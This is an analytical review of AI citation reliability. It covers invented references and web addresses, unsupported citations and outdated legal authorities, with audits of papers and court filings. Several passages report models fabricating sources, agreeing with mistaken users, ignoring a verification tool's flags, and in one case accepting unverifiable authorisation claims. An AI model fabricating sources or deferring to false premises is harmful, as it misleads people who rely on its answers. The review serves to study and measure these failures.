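Newer models don't handle every kind of unverified premise better than older ones. According to Anthropic's *System Card* for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September 2026), Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5.

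Tests by other organisations also show progress. BullshitBench asks nonsensical questions that use real terminology. The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts* reports that models from every vendor accepted such questions at least half the time before the third quarter of 2025. Claude models began to push back more than 70% of the time towards the end of that year. According to Arena, three model judges grade the responses and give only partial credit to a model that points out some problems but still engages with the premise.

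Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, describes a test by the broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard that used false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Popular chatbots mostly debunked the stories, but the AI summaries above search results did worse. Well-known propaganda may be easier to reject than an obscure error because fact-checkers have often published a rebuttal that the model can find.

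Many people also use much weaker models. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (Pandey, Pandey and Raghu, 2026) tested the model of about 3 billion parameters that Apple provides to app developers. The model gave confident answers to 69% of 110 questions with false premises. Three other small models did so for 7% to 26%, so size alone doesn't explain the result. Visible features such as length, hedging and stated confidence hardly distinguished the Apple model's confident wrong answers from its confident right ones.

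Pandey and colleagues reduced such errors from 75% to 3% by sampling several answers to each question and withholding an answer when the samples differed. This works when the invented detail changes from sample to sample. It would probably not help with Jones's $3 items, because every sample could multiply 14 by 3 and give the same answer, $42.

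## Whether the cited source exists

Citation existence means that the cited item is real and that a reader can find it. This is the easiest property of a citation to check, because it usually takes a title search rather than a judgment about content. But researchers use different criteria to separate real citations from invented ones, so their counts differ.

### Near misses

Lewis and colleagues named retrieval-augmented generation in a 2020 paper. If a model gives the right title and authors but dates the paper 2018, the paper still exists and a reader will find it. If the model credits the same authors with a title they never wrote, the cited paper doesn't exist.

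In other cases, whether a reference counts as real depends on the matching rule. Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, counted a reference as real if its title and authors closely matched those of a publication. They allowed mistakes in the volume, page numbers and DOI (digital object identifier, a permanent code for a publication). A test that matches only titles would also accept a real title with invented authors.

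A web address can also stop working after someone cites it. The reader can't open the page, just as with an invented address, but the page did exist and a web archive may have a copy.

An invented reference is hardest to notice when its DOI is real but belongs to another paper. In Linardon and colleagues' test, GPT-4o supplied DOIs for 33 of its 35 invented references, and 21 of those DOIs led to unrelated articles. A program that only checks whether the link opens would pass all 21. To catch them, it would also have to compare the title on the page with the title in the reference.

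### How a model composes a reference

Without search, a model writes a reference one token at a time, like any other text. Its training data contained many reference lists, so it has learned their form: surnames, a year, a title in the field's usual words, and a journal that covers the subject. If many papers in that data cite the same work, the most likely tokens may reproduce the real reference. When few papers cite it, the most likely tokens still form a reference, but the work described may not exist, and the model has no catalogue to check.

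For *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, Walters and Wilder (2023) collected 636 references from 84 short papers written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. According to a summary in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026), the invented references always combined a real journal with an article title that didn't exist.

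Models also invent fewer references on familiar topics. Linardon and colleagues had GPT-4o write six literature reviews in June 2025, two on each of three disorders. It invented 6% of the references on major depressive disorder, which has a huge literature, but 28% on binge eating disorder and 29% on body dysmorphic disorder. They ran each prompt only once, so the exact rates could easily change in a repeat.

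An invented reference is normally a retrieval failure, because no record of a suitable source reached the model's context. Supplying real records would fix it. It is also a verification failure if the system had a search tool and could have looked up the title. But if no publication supports the claim, no search could supply a reference, so the model should have declined to give one. Inventing one is then a reasoning failure rather than a retrieval failure.

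Mallett (2025) reported on the GPT-4o study in November 2025, in *Study: ChatGPT Fabricates References More Than Half the Time*. The headline is wrong. GPT-4o invented 35 of 176 references (19.9%). Another 64 referred to real publications but had errors, most often in the DOI. The total exceeds half (56%) only when both groups are counted.

Linardon and colleagues also don't report whether web search was on, though they say they didn't use retrieval-augmented prompts. The wrong DOIs suggest that GPT-4o mostly wrote from parametric memory, since a search result would usually have supplied the right one. The 19.9% therefore shouldn't be read as the error rate of a chatbot that searches.

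### An audit of 111 million references

Tests like these measure what a model writes, but not how many invented references end up in papers. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) estimated that number from 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from three collections of preprints (papers posted before peer review) and from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles.

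They tested existence by title, in three steps:

1. They searched for each title in an index built from Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, two large databases of academic work. This matched 95.1% of the references.
2. GPT-4o mini removed entries that were unlikely to be academic works and repaired badly extracted titles. After a second search, 1.54% remained unmatched.
3. They looked up the rest in Google Scholar and accepted a title if a matching record appeared or if several papers cited it consistently.

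A real title can fail to match because of formatting faults or because no database lists the work, and some did long before chatbots existed. The share of unmatched titles stayed fairly stable until late 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and then rose. Zhao and colleagues treat the earlier share as the ordinary error rate and attribute only the excess to AI. If 1% of references went unmatched before 2023 and 1.4% do now, they would attribute 400 of every 100,000 references to AI, but couldn't identify which 400.

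| Collection | References checked | Excess unmatched, August 2025 | Estimated invented references that month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics, computing) | 44.1 million | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv (biology) | 21.2 million | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN (social sciences, law, humanities) | 26.8 million | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 19.2 million | 0.27% | 8,140 |

Zhao and colleagues estimate 146,932 invented references for all of 2025, which is more than they found individually. Their data end in August, so the total assumes that the trends continued to December. They also sampled only 10% of recent PubMed Central papers, and the 8,140 in the table is far too large for the sample alone, so it must already be scaled up.

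They call the estimate conservative because the title test allows for spelling and formatting errors. The test also misses references that give a real title with invented authors or cite a real paper that doesn't support the claim. Coverage is poor in fields whose references leave out titles. An invented title that several papers have already copied can pass the Google Scholar step, and Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of such entries there.

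But the method could also overcount, because it assumes that the ordinary error rate would have stayed the same without AI. That rate might have risen for other reasons, such as more references to work that databases don't yet list. The measured rise was larger in arXiv subfields with more signs of AI-assisted writing (a correlation of 0.44), so AI is a likely main cause, but it may not explain the whole excess.

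A separate audit shows how much the total depends on the method used to identify invented references. Topaz and colleagues checked 97.1 million references in PubMed Central papers from January 2023 to February 2026 and flagged only 4,046 as invented, according to The Decoder's *AI hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines*. They judged references individually and used AI to distinguish invented references from formatting discrepancies. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* gives their 2025 rate as one paper in 458, or roughly 0.008% of references. This is less than one-thirtieth of Zhao and colleagues' 0.27% for August of that year.

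The trend is more reliable than either total. Both audits found the steepest rise from mid-2024, and the rate Topaz and colleagues reported rose from one paper in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) found a similar trend in *HalluCitation Matters*. They flagged suspicious reference titles in 17,842 papers from computational linguistics conferences, then checked each flagged title by hand against the original PDF and the web. The share of papers with an invented reference rose from 0.28% in 2024 to 2.59% in 2025.

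Checking by hand matters because software can create the errors it is meant to detect. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers led to no digital object. The second version corrects that result and explains that text extracted from PDFs can lose spaces, which breaks real identifiers and makes them look invented.

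Most affected papers contain only a few bad references. On arXiv, the share of papers with up to 10% of their references unmatched grew by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched grew by only 0.1 points. If one reference in a list of 40 is invented, a reviewer who checks five at random has a 12.5% chance of finding it.

### Court filings and official reports

In the first well-known court case, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York judge sanctioned two lawyers for a brief full of decisions that ChatGPT had made up (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of such cases, which held an estimated 712 in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184, including 1,492 in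 the United States, according to Vaquill's legal AI blog.

Besides invented cases, Charlotin's database includes decisions about false quotations and misrepresented rulings, and a few where nobody confirmed the use of AI. It leaves out every filing in which the court didn't notice the errors or didn't comment on them, so part of the growth may come from judges who now know what to look for.

AI answers can cite nonexistent sources even when a search tool is used. In November 2026 the Guardian reported that a senior crown prosecutor in England had cited a case that didn't exist. The newspaper understood that the reference came from an AI response during an internet search, according to an excerpt in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (The Cedar Lounge Revolution, 2026).

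Governments have also published invented references. Zhao and colleagues give a US report on children's health as an example. Bhattacharya's *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (2026) describes five cases in which AI errors in official or quasi-official documents embarrassed governments.

### Invented web addresses

Chatbots that search usually cite web addresses rather than bibliographic references. In April 2026, Rao and colleagues tested about 23,000 addresses from ten models and agents that had answered the same research queries. They requested each page and counted an error or failed connection as a dead link, except for the error that sites usually send when they block automated visitors.

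They then looked for each dead link in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of saved web pages. If the archive had a copy, the page once existed and they called the link stale. If it had none, they counted the address as invented. These are seven of the ten:

| System | Dead links | Stale | Counted as invented |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 7.8% | 4.8% | 3.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 8.5% | 5.2% | 3.2% |
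| OpenAI deep research | 10.1% | 6.6% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 5.9% | 1.1% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.4% | 0% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4o search preview | 8.8% | 0% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 18.5% | 5.2% | 13.3% |

Rao and colleagues conclude that deep research agents invent web addresses more often than models with ordinary search (10.7% against 4.8%). But they tested only two such agents, and Google's agent supplied almost three quarters of the addresses. OpenAI's agent invented addresses less often than most of the ordinary search models, so the higher rate mainly reflects Google's agent.

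A model that cites pages from a real search index will sometimes cite one that has since gone offline. The GPT models with ordinary search had no such stale links, which suggests that they wrote their dead addresses from parametric memory. The samples were small, though, at 296 to 402 addresses per model. The researchers also extracted addresses from the text by pattern matching, so an address cut in the wrong place could look invented.

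Rao and colleagues describe their rates as lower bounds. That seems too strong, because the Wayback Machine doesn't hold every page, so a real page that disappeared before anyone archived it counts as invented.

To correct the links, they wrote a small program called urlhealth and gave it to three models as a tool. The program labels an address as live, dead with an archived copy, probably invented, or unknown. The model checks the addresses in its draft, replaces the ones that fail, and can repeat this over several rounds. On 435 questions from experts in various fields, the share of dead links fell sharply:

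| Model | Without the tool | With the tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% |

The true rates after correction are probably somewhat higher. The program couldn't classify 10% to 20% of the addresses, mostly because sites blocked it or timed out. When the researchers opened 600 unclassified addresses from an earlier run in a real browser, 11% were dead. At that rate, about 2% of GPT-5.1's addresses would be dead on top of the 0.6%.

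The method also needs a model that acts on the result. GPT-5 nano, a much smaller model, called the tool but kept proposing addresses that the tool had flagged, in some cases through 14 rounds, and 7.5% of its final links were still not live. Failing to act on a detected error counts as a verification failure.

### Why an existence check reassures falsely

A model can satisfy urlhealth by replacing a dead link with any page that loads, even one that doesn't support the claim. In *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026), three open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) answered unsolved biomedical research questions using ten tools that search biomedical databases. Jeong checked whether the 4,863 identifiers the models cited were real, and then whether the real ones supported the claims attached to them.

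About 35 identifiers, or 0.7%, were invented. The first check overstated this number more than tenfold because it counted look-ups that had failed temporarily as missing records. Most of the identifiers invented by one model, GLM-5.1, were clinical trial registration numbers.

A model judge then read the title and abstract of each real source and found that 15.9% didn't support the claim. A second judge, from a different model family, found 10.6%. Jeong treats both figures as provisional, because people without medical training flagged fewer when they checked a sample, and experts haven't yet reviewed the verdicts.

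Even by the lower figure, the existence check would have removed about 35 bad citations and passed roughly 500 others. By the first judge's count, it would have passed 740. It would therefore have caught only 5% to 7% of the bad citations, while passing more than 99% of all citations. DeepSeek-V4 had the best existence score, at 99.8%, but 13.1% of its real citations failed the first judge's test.

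In one answer, a model wrote that a COVID-19 vaccine had remained about 91% effective against symptomatic disease, and cited record 34407296 in PubMed, an index of biomedical papers. The figure is roughly right, and the model named the correct trial, but the record is an eye study that never mentions a vaccine. Comparing the record's title with the trial's name would have exposed this error, but that check wouldn't expose a citation to a vaccine trial that reports a different result.

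## Whether the cited source supports the claim

A source supports a claim if one can truthfully say "according to this source, [claim]", even if the source is wrong. In *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested support because even medical experts can disagree about whether a claim is true, while a reader who can open the source can judge whether it supports the claim. They also note that a model could get a perfect score by copying its sources word for word, so a high support rate doesn't mean the answer is good.

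Rashkin and colleagues proposed the measure in 2021, scoring a response 1 if a human reviewer would agree that it is true given the evidence, and 0 otherwise. According to Wu and colleagues, Gao and colleagues extended this in 2023 by averaging over the sentences of a response.

### Citation recall and precision

Researchers now usually report a version of that average as citation recall, together with citation precision:

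recall = sentences that their citations fully support / all sentences

precision = citations that help to support their sentence / all citations

A citation helps if it supports the whole sentence by itself, or if it supports a part of the sentence that the other citations don't. Suppose a model answers the Kinshasa question in four sentences. Document 2 names the capital, document 4 reports the coup, document 5 gives the year of independence, and document 3 is irrelevant.

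| Sentence | Documents cited | Fully supported? | Citations that help |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kinshasa is the capital of the DR Congo. | 2 | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| A coup took place in the capital on 28 March 2004. | 2 and 4 | Yes | 2 of 2 |
| The country had become independent in 1960. | 3 and 5 | Yes | 1 of 2 |
| The leaders of the coup fled abroad. | 4 | No | 0 of 1 |

Recall is 3/4, or 75%, and precision is 4/6, or 67%. If the model cited all four documents after every sentence, recall would stay at 75% but precision would drop to 4/16, or 25%. If it removed the citation from the last sentence, precision would rise to 80%, although the claim about the coup's leaders would still have no support.

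### Right answers with missing citations

A wrong answer, such as "1960" for the date of the coup, also lowers recall, so neither measure separates citation failures from wrong answers. CiteControl, a benchmark that Buchmann and Gurevych first released in October 2025 and extended in 2026, therefore scores citations only on questions that the model answered correctly. Its "recall" is the share of the needed documents that the model cites, unlike the sentence-based recall above. CiteControl counts only a limited number of citations per answer, so a model can't raise its score by citing everything.

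The 18 models answered questions from four datasets. RepliQA and BoolQ-M questions each need one document. In RepliQA the answer appears in that document word for word, while BoolQ-M answers are "yes" or "no". MuSiQue questions have two to four hops. NeoQA, which uses invented news articles, mixes two-hop questions with questions about the time between two events. These are the scores of five models, in percent:

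| Model | RepliQA | BoolQ-M | MuSiQue | NeoQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 100 | 87.0 | 93.8 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.6 | 99.9 | 80.5 | 91.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 99.8 | 99.9 | 76.1 | 81.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98.2 | 98.8 | 49.1 | 61.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 41.4 | 44.6 | 14.1 | 8.6 |

Citing a single document is nearly solved for all but the smallest models. GPT-5.2 scores 87.0 on MuSiQue, but this score includes partial credit, and a reader needs every document to check an answer. An answer that cites one of two needed documents scores 50. If every incompletely cited answer from GPT-5.2 scored 50, 26% of its correct answers would have incomplete citations.

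Models most reliably cited the document that contains the answer, and more often left out the documents from earlier hops. In the Kinshasa example, they would cite document 4 and omit document 2. The models did almost perfectly on BoolQ-M's yes/no questions, whose answers don't appear word for word in the documents, so the lack of a word-for-word match doesn't explain the omissions by itself. On NeoQA, most models cited better on the time-span questions, where no document contains the answer, than on the two-hop questions. Buchmann and Gurevych suggest that a document with the exact answer makes models less likely to cite the others. That fits the results, although the time-span and two-hop questions may also differ in difficulty.

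Scoring only correct answers raises Qwen3-32B's score on MuSiQue from 62.5 to 76.1 and GPT-5.2's from 80.2 to 87.0. But each model is then graded on its own set of questions, probably the easier ones. GPT-5.2 answered 68.6% of the MuSiQue questions correctly and Llama-3.3-70B only 29.6%, so it would be fairer to compare them on the questions both got right.

Buchmann and Gurevych also tried to repair the citations of six models. They combined each model's own citations with scores from two search methods and from the model's attention, the internal weights that control how much each earlier token affects the next one. The combination had the best average for all six, and search helped most with the early documents that models tend to leave out.

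### Working links, unsupported claims

CiteControl uses short answers and about 20 fixed documents. In *Cited but Not Verified* (May 2026), Onweller, Lumer and colleagues tested citations to open web pages in long reports. They gave 14 models a search tool and research queries, then used a program to split each report into sentences and pair every sentence with its citations. The program fetched each cited page and checked whether the link worked, whether the page was on the same topic as the sentence, and whether it supported the sentence's facts. A model judged the last two. The table shows results for eight of the 14 models.

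| Model | Link works | On topic | Facts supported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

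Links from 12 of the 14 models worked more than 94% of the time, but for the 11 frontier models, the cited pages supported the facts in only 39% to 77% of cases. Onweller and colleagues call this support rate factual accuracy, although it measures whether a claim agrees with the cited page, not whether it is true. Newer models didn't always score higher. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 7 points above Sonnet 4.5, but Claude Opus 4.6 scored 23 points below Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored 11 points below GPT-5.2.

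They then limited two models to between 2 and 150 tool calls per report. The share of supported facts fell as the limit rose:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The average fall was 42 percentage points, although nearly all the links still worked and at least 92% of the pages were on topic at every limit. Onweller and colleagues conclude that the models suffer from information overload, in which they keep finding suitable pages but mix up what the pages say.

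### How much of the fall could come from the measurement?

A judge that is equally strict at every search depth can lower all the scores, but its strictness can't explain why they fall as search depth increases. The measurement could explain the fall only if more searching changed the reports in a way that the scoring penalises. This could happen in at least three ways.

The program applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. A model with more material may write longer paragraphs with one citation at the end. If the page supports only the last of five sentences, the paragraph scores 20%. The topic score would hardly change, since all five sentences are probably on the same subject. The low score isn't purely an artefact, because a reader might also take the citation to cover the whole paragraph, but this is a different fault from misreading a page.

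The judge also compares a sentence with one cited page at a time. A sentence that correctly combines information from two pages can fail both comparisons, as the second sentence of the Kinshasa answer would. A model that has read more pages will probably write more sentences like that.

The judge also scored a fact as unsupported if it was missing from the page's text or the judge was uncertain. For the topic test, the judge received only the first 5,000 characters of each page, or roughly 800 words. Onweller and colleagues don't mention a limit for the fact test. If the same limit applied, any fact that appeared only after that point would count as missing, and deeper searches may well lead to longer pages.

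Suppose the scores at two tool calls are right and the true support rate never changed. To produce the scores at 150 calls, the scoring would have to wrongly reject 28% of Claude Opus 4.6's supported citations and 79% of GPT-5.4's. The 28% is plausible. The 79% is too high for a page limit alone to explain, though a change in how GPT-5.4 places its citations could account for a lot of it. So GPT-5.4's citations probably did get worse, while measurement error could explain most of the fall for Claude Opus 4.6.

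The scores at two tool calls are also uncertain, because reports written after so few calls have few citations. Onweller and colleagues don't give the number of citations behind each score, so GPT-5.4's 78.6% could be 11 out of 14. They describe a set of 130 queries, but all 14 success rates they report (the share of queries that produced a cited report) are multiples of 1/30, and some, such as 83.3%, can't come from 130 queries. Between 10 and 100 calls, where the samples are presumably larger, the score falls by only 9 points for GPT-5.4 and 16 for Claude Opus 4.6.

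People reviewed 50 to 100 of the judge's verdicts to calibrate the judge, but the published results include no agreement rate. Human checks of a sample of citations at each depth against the full pages would answer most of these questions.

### Medical answers

Wu and colleagues' SourceCheckup is an earlier test of the same kind. GPT-4 wrote 1,200 questions based on pages from the Mayo Clinic, the physicians' reference UpToDate, and a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice. In January 2024, five models answered the questions and cited sources. GPT-4 then split the answers into individual statements and compared each statement with every source in the same answer. A statement counted as supported if at least one source supported it.

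GPT-4 gave working links 99.2% of the time with web search and 69.2% without it. Its sources supported 69.4% of its statements with search and 42.2% without. They fully supported 54.3% of its answers with search and 22.7% without. The weakest model, Gemini Pro without search, had full support for only 7.6% of its answers.

GPT-4 with search made about six statements per answer. If each statement had an independent 69.4% chance of being supported, only about 10% of answers would be fully supported. In fact 54.3% were, so the unsupported statements were concentrated in some of the answers. One reason is that more than 20% of the answers had no sources, even though the prompt asked for them. Among answers that did have sources, at least 68% were fully supported. Support also depended on the type of question. Close to 80% of answers to the Mayo Clinic questions were fully supported, but only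 around 30% of answers to the Reddit questions were.

These models are long out of date. GPT-4o with web search had nearly the same rates in the *Nature Communications* version of *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025). About 30% of the model's statements lacked support, and almost half of its answers weren't fully supported.

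*Does the Citation Matter?* (autumn 2026) examines the AI Overviews that Google shows above its search results. In one case, an overview included an instruction to keep a child awake, which none of the cited pages gave. *Verifiable by Construction* (autumn 2026) asks models to back their clinical claims with word-for-word quotations. It checks whether every claim has a quotation, whether the quotation matches the source, and whether it is enough to establish the claim. A program can do the second check by comparing text, but the third requires judgment.

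Human authors also make citation errors. *Med-V1* (2026) applied a small model to 57,000 pairs of statements and sources from clinical guidelines, and reviewers confirmed 32 cases where the source contradicted the statement. This rate of about one in 1,800 can't be compared with the rates above, because it leaves out sources that don't mention the claim and any contradictions the model missed.

### Citation quality in DRACO

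*DRACO* (2026), a benchmark from the search company Perplexity, grades research reports on 100 tasks, using a checklist that experts wrote for each task. The checklists average about 39 criteria, of which about five concern citations. A model judge marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the score is the weighted share of the available points. On the citation criteria, Perplexity's own agent scored 64.6%, Claude Opus 4.6 with a search tool 56.2%, Gemini Deep Research 51.5% and OpenAI's o3 agent 45.8%.

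Perplexity's product came first on its own benchmark, which is a reason for caution. However, the tasks came from requests where users had been unhappy with Perplexity's earlier answer, and the experts revised any task on which Perplexity's agent scored above 90%. If anything, both choices should work against Perplexity.

A report scores well on the citation criteria mainly by citing the right primary documents, so Perplexity's citation score of 64.6% doesn't mean that 35.4% of its citations fail to support their claims. Weighting every criterion equally raises the score to 75.1% on the same reports.

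### Why published rates disagree

The four-sentence Kinshasa answer shows how much the scoring rule alone can change a result. The answer is the same in every row of this table. The judge is strict, so document 4 doesn't support the sentence about "the capital" without document 2.

| Scoring rule | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Judge all of a sentence's citations together (citation recall) | 3 of 4, 75% |
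| Require one source that supports the whole sentence, as in SourceCheckup | 2 of 4, 50% |
| Judge each pair of sentence and citation alone, as in *Cited but Not Verified* | 2 of 6, 33% |
| Require support for the entire answer | 0 of 1, 0% |
| Leave out sentences whose support is undecided because document 4 is offline | 2 of 2, 100% |

Studies also differ in what they count as one claim. If a sentence gives the rate of a disease as 28.4% for men and 1.2% for women, SourceCheckup splits it into two statements. If the source has only the figure for men, one of the two statements is supported, whereas a test of whole sentences would count the sentence as unsupported. Splitting usually raises the support rate when sentences are partly supported, but it doesn't make an answer more likely to count as fully supported.

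Studies differ in how they score claims that have no citation. In *DREAM* (2026), two open-source research agents scored 4.78 and 1.03 for citation integrity, mainly because they rarely cited anything. The agent that scored 4.78 still had the best factuality score of the three tested. *Does the Citation Matter?* instead leaves uncited statements out of its support rate and reports them separately. It found 24,060 statements in Google's overviews but could score only 12,175 of them against a source, so at most 51% of all the statements could have confirmed support.

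Evaluators also disagree about partial support, especially when a claim requires a small inference from the source. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) gives the example of a model citing a source that advises against a drug if eGFR, a measure of kidney function, is below 30. The model cites it for the claim that a patient with an eGFR of 72 needs no change of dose. In borderline cases like this, two physicians accepted 82% of the claims and GPT-5.5 accepted 68%. Rejecting the citation seems right here, because the drug might still require a lower dose at some eGFR above 30, although a doctor may know that it doesn't.

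Web pages also change or disappear between the time a model reads them and the time someone checks the citation. A checker can count a missing page as a failure or leave it out of the calculation, and the choice has a large effect. Reddit blocks many automated checks, so Rao and colleagues calculated GPT-5.1's rate of dead links in two ways. The rate was 8.5% with all its Reddit links counted as working and 26.7% with all of them counted as dead. The rate of dead links also varies by subject. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, 4.0% of links were dead in mathematics and 17.4% in medicine, so a support test that counts dead links as failures would make its medical answers look worse than a test that skips them.

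Finally, changing the judge can shift the measured support rate as much as a real difference between models would. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, an automatic classifier and human coders disagreed on 19 of 100 statements. The humans found support in 16 of those 19, so their support rate was 13 percentage points higher than the classifier's. Jeong's two judges also disagreed about how many biomedical citations lacked support.

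DRACO shows the same effect on overall scores, which include much more than citations. Perplexity's best agent scored 70.5% with Gemini 3 Pro as the judge, 75.5% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 50.4% with GPT-5.2. The top four systems ranked in the same order under all three judges, but fifth and sixth place changed. OpenAI's o3 agent was 5 points ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 when Gemini was the judge and 9 points behind when Claude Sonnet was. A ranking within one study can therefore stay the same under a different judge when the gaps are large, but support rates from different studies can't be compared unless the studies used the same rules and the same judge.

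## Whether the cited source is the right authority

A source can exist and support a claim but still be the wrong authority for it. A higher court may have overruled the cited decision, or the decision may apply only in another state. A journal may have retracted a cited paper because its results are unreliable. A newer guideline may have replaced the one the model cites. A cited news story may be a copy of another publisher's work.

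*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) describes an outdated answer about American abortion law from Lexis+ AI, a research tool for lawyers. The answer applied the standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992), in which the US Supreme Court barred states from placing an "undue burden" on abortion before a fetus is viable. The Court had overruled *Casey* in 2022. The answer linked to *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a real case that describes *Casey* and that no court had overturned.

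Lexis+ AI displayed a positive symbol beside *Reynolds* from its citator, a service that tracks whether later decisions have weakened a case. The symbol was accurate for *Reynolds*, but the rule in the answer came from *Casey*. Catching this error requires tracing the rule back to the case that established it.

The right authority also depends on the question. For a historian asking what the Supreme Court decided in 1992, *Casey* is the best source.

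### Who was meant to check

Suppose a lawyer asks which standard applies to abortion restrictions today, and a tool answers "undue burden". A correct answer requires the 2022 decision that overturned that standard. If the search returned only older cases, this is a retrieval failure, because adding the 2022 decision would fix the answer.

Applying *Casey* is a reasoning failure if the model's context showed that the case was no longer law. Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI, which searches articles written by the company's lawyers, probably made this mistake. It gave *Casey*'s undue burden standard and cited three articles that all discuss the reversal, one with "Overturning of Roe v. Wade" in its title. But the tool may have passed the model only excerpts that left out the reversal, in which case retrieval failed.

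Either case is also a verification failure if the lawyer or a program inside the tool was supposed to check the law's current status. American lawyers have a professional duty to supervise work done for them, so a company can reasonably expect them to run a citator check. But Magesh and colleagues point out that checking every claim and citation by hand uses up much of the time the tool is meant to save.

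Leaving this check to the users of a general chatbot is much less reasonable. In *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, Reeves (2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. Even someone who opened *Reynolds* might not realise that the standard it describes was out of date.

Retracted papers raise the same problem. Jeong checks whether a cited biomedical paper exists and whether it supports the claim, and a retracted paper could pass both checks if its abstract still supports the claim. The publisher's page normally carries a retraction notice, but a copy on the author's website may not. A model that reads a copy without the notice can't tell from its context that the paper was retracted, so the system has to look up the paper's status separately.

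### Legal research tools in 2024

Magesh and colleagues tested three commercial tools on 202 legal questions in spring 2024. They preregistered the study by filing the questions publicly before running them, so they couldn't select questions that the tools were known to fail. They had already tried one of the questions, about the undue burden standard. The set had 80 general research questions, 70 about particular jurisdictions or changes in the law, 22 with false premises and 30 about simple facts.

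Graders with legal expertise read every response. They used these definitions:

- A response is **correct** if it is accurate and relevant, even if it answers only part of the question.
- A correct response is **grounded** if its key claims cite legal documents that support them and apply to the question.
- It is **misgrounded** if it misreads a cited document or cites an inapplicable one, and **ungrounded** if its key claims have no citations.

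A response counted as hallucinated if it was incorrect or misgrounded. This is broader than testing whether the source supports the claim, because a citation to a case from the wrong jurisdiction fails even if the case contains the claim. Refusals and ungrounded responses counted as incomplete.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
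| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

An additional grader, working only from the written criteria, agreed with the original labels on 85.4% of a sample of 48 responses.

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI had the same hallucination rate, but Ask Practical Law AI gave far fewer complete answers. When incomplete responses are excluded, Lexis+ AI hallucinated in about 21% of its answers, compared with roughly 45% for both Westlaw and Ask Practical Law AI. GPT-4, without a legal database, hallucinated on more questions than any of these three tools. But the answers Westlaw and Ask Practical Law AI did give weren't significantly more reliable than GPT-4's.

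LexisNexis had advertised "hallucination-free linked legal citations". That claim is defensible only if it means that the links lead to real documents.

Magesh and colleagues then compared each hallucinated response with the documents the tool had retrieved and assigned one or more likely causes:

| Contributing cause, as a share of hallucinated responses | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
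| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poor retrieval | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Inapplicable authority | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Reasoning error | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Agreeing with a mistaken user | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Inapplicable authority affected 6% to 8% of all responses from each tool, calculated by multiplying its share of the tool's hallucinations by the tool's hallucination rate. It makes up a smaller share of Westlaw's hallucinations only because Westlaw made so many other errors. Poor retrieval also affected 6% to 8% of responses. Reasoning errors affected about 5% of responses from Lexis+ AI, 8% from Ask Practical Law AI and 20% from Westlaw, so they account for nearly all of Westlaw's higher hallucination rate. Westlaw also wrote the longest answers, averaging 350 words, and a single false statement was enough for an answer to count as hallucinated.

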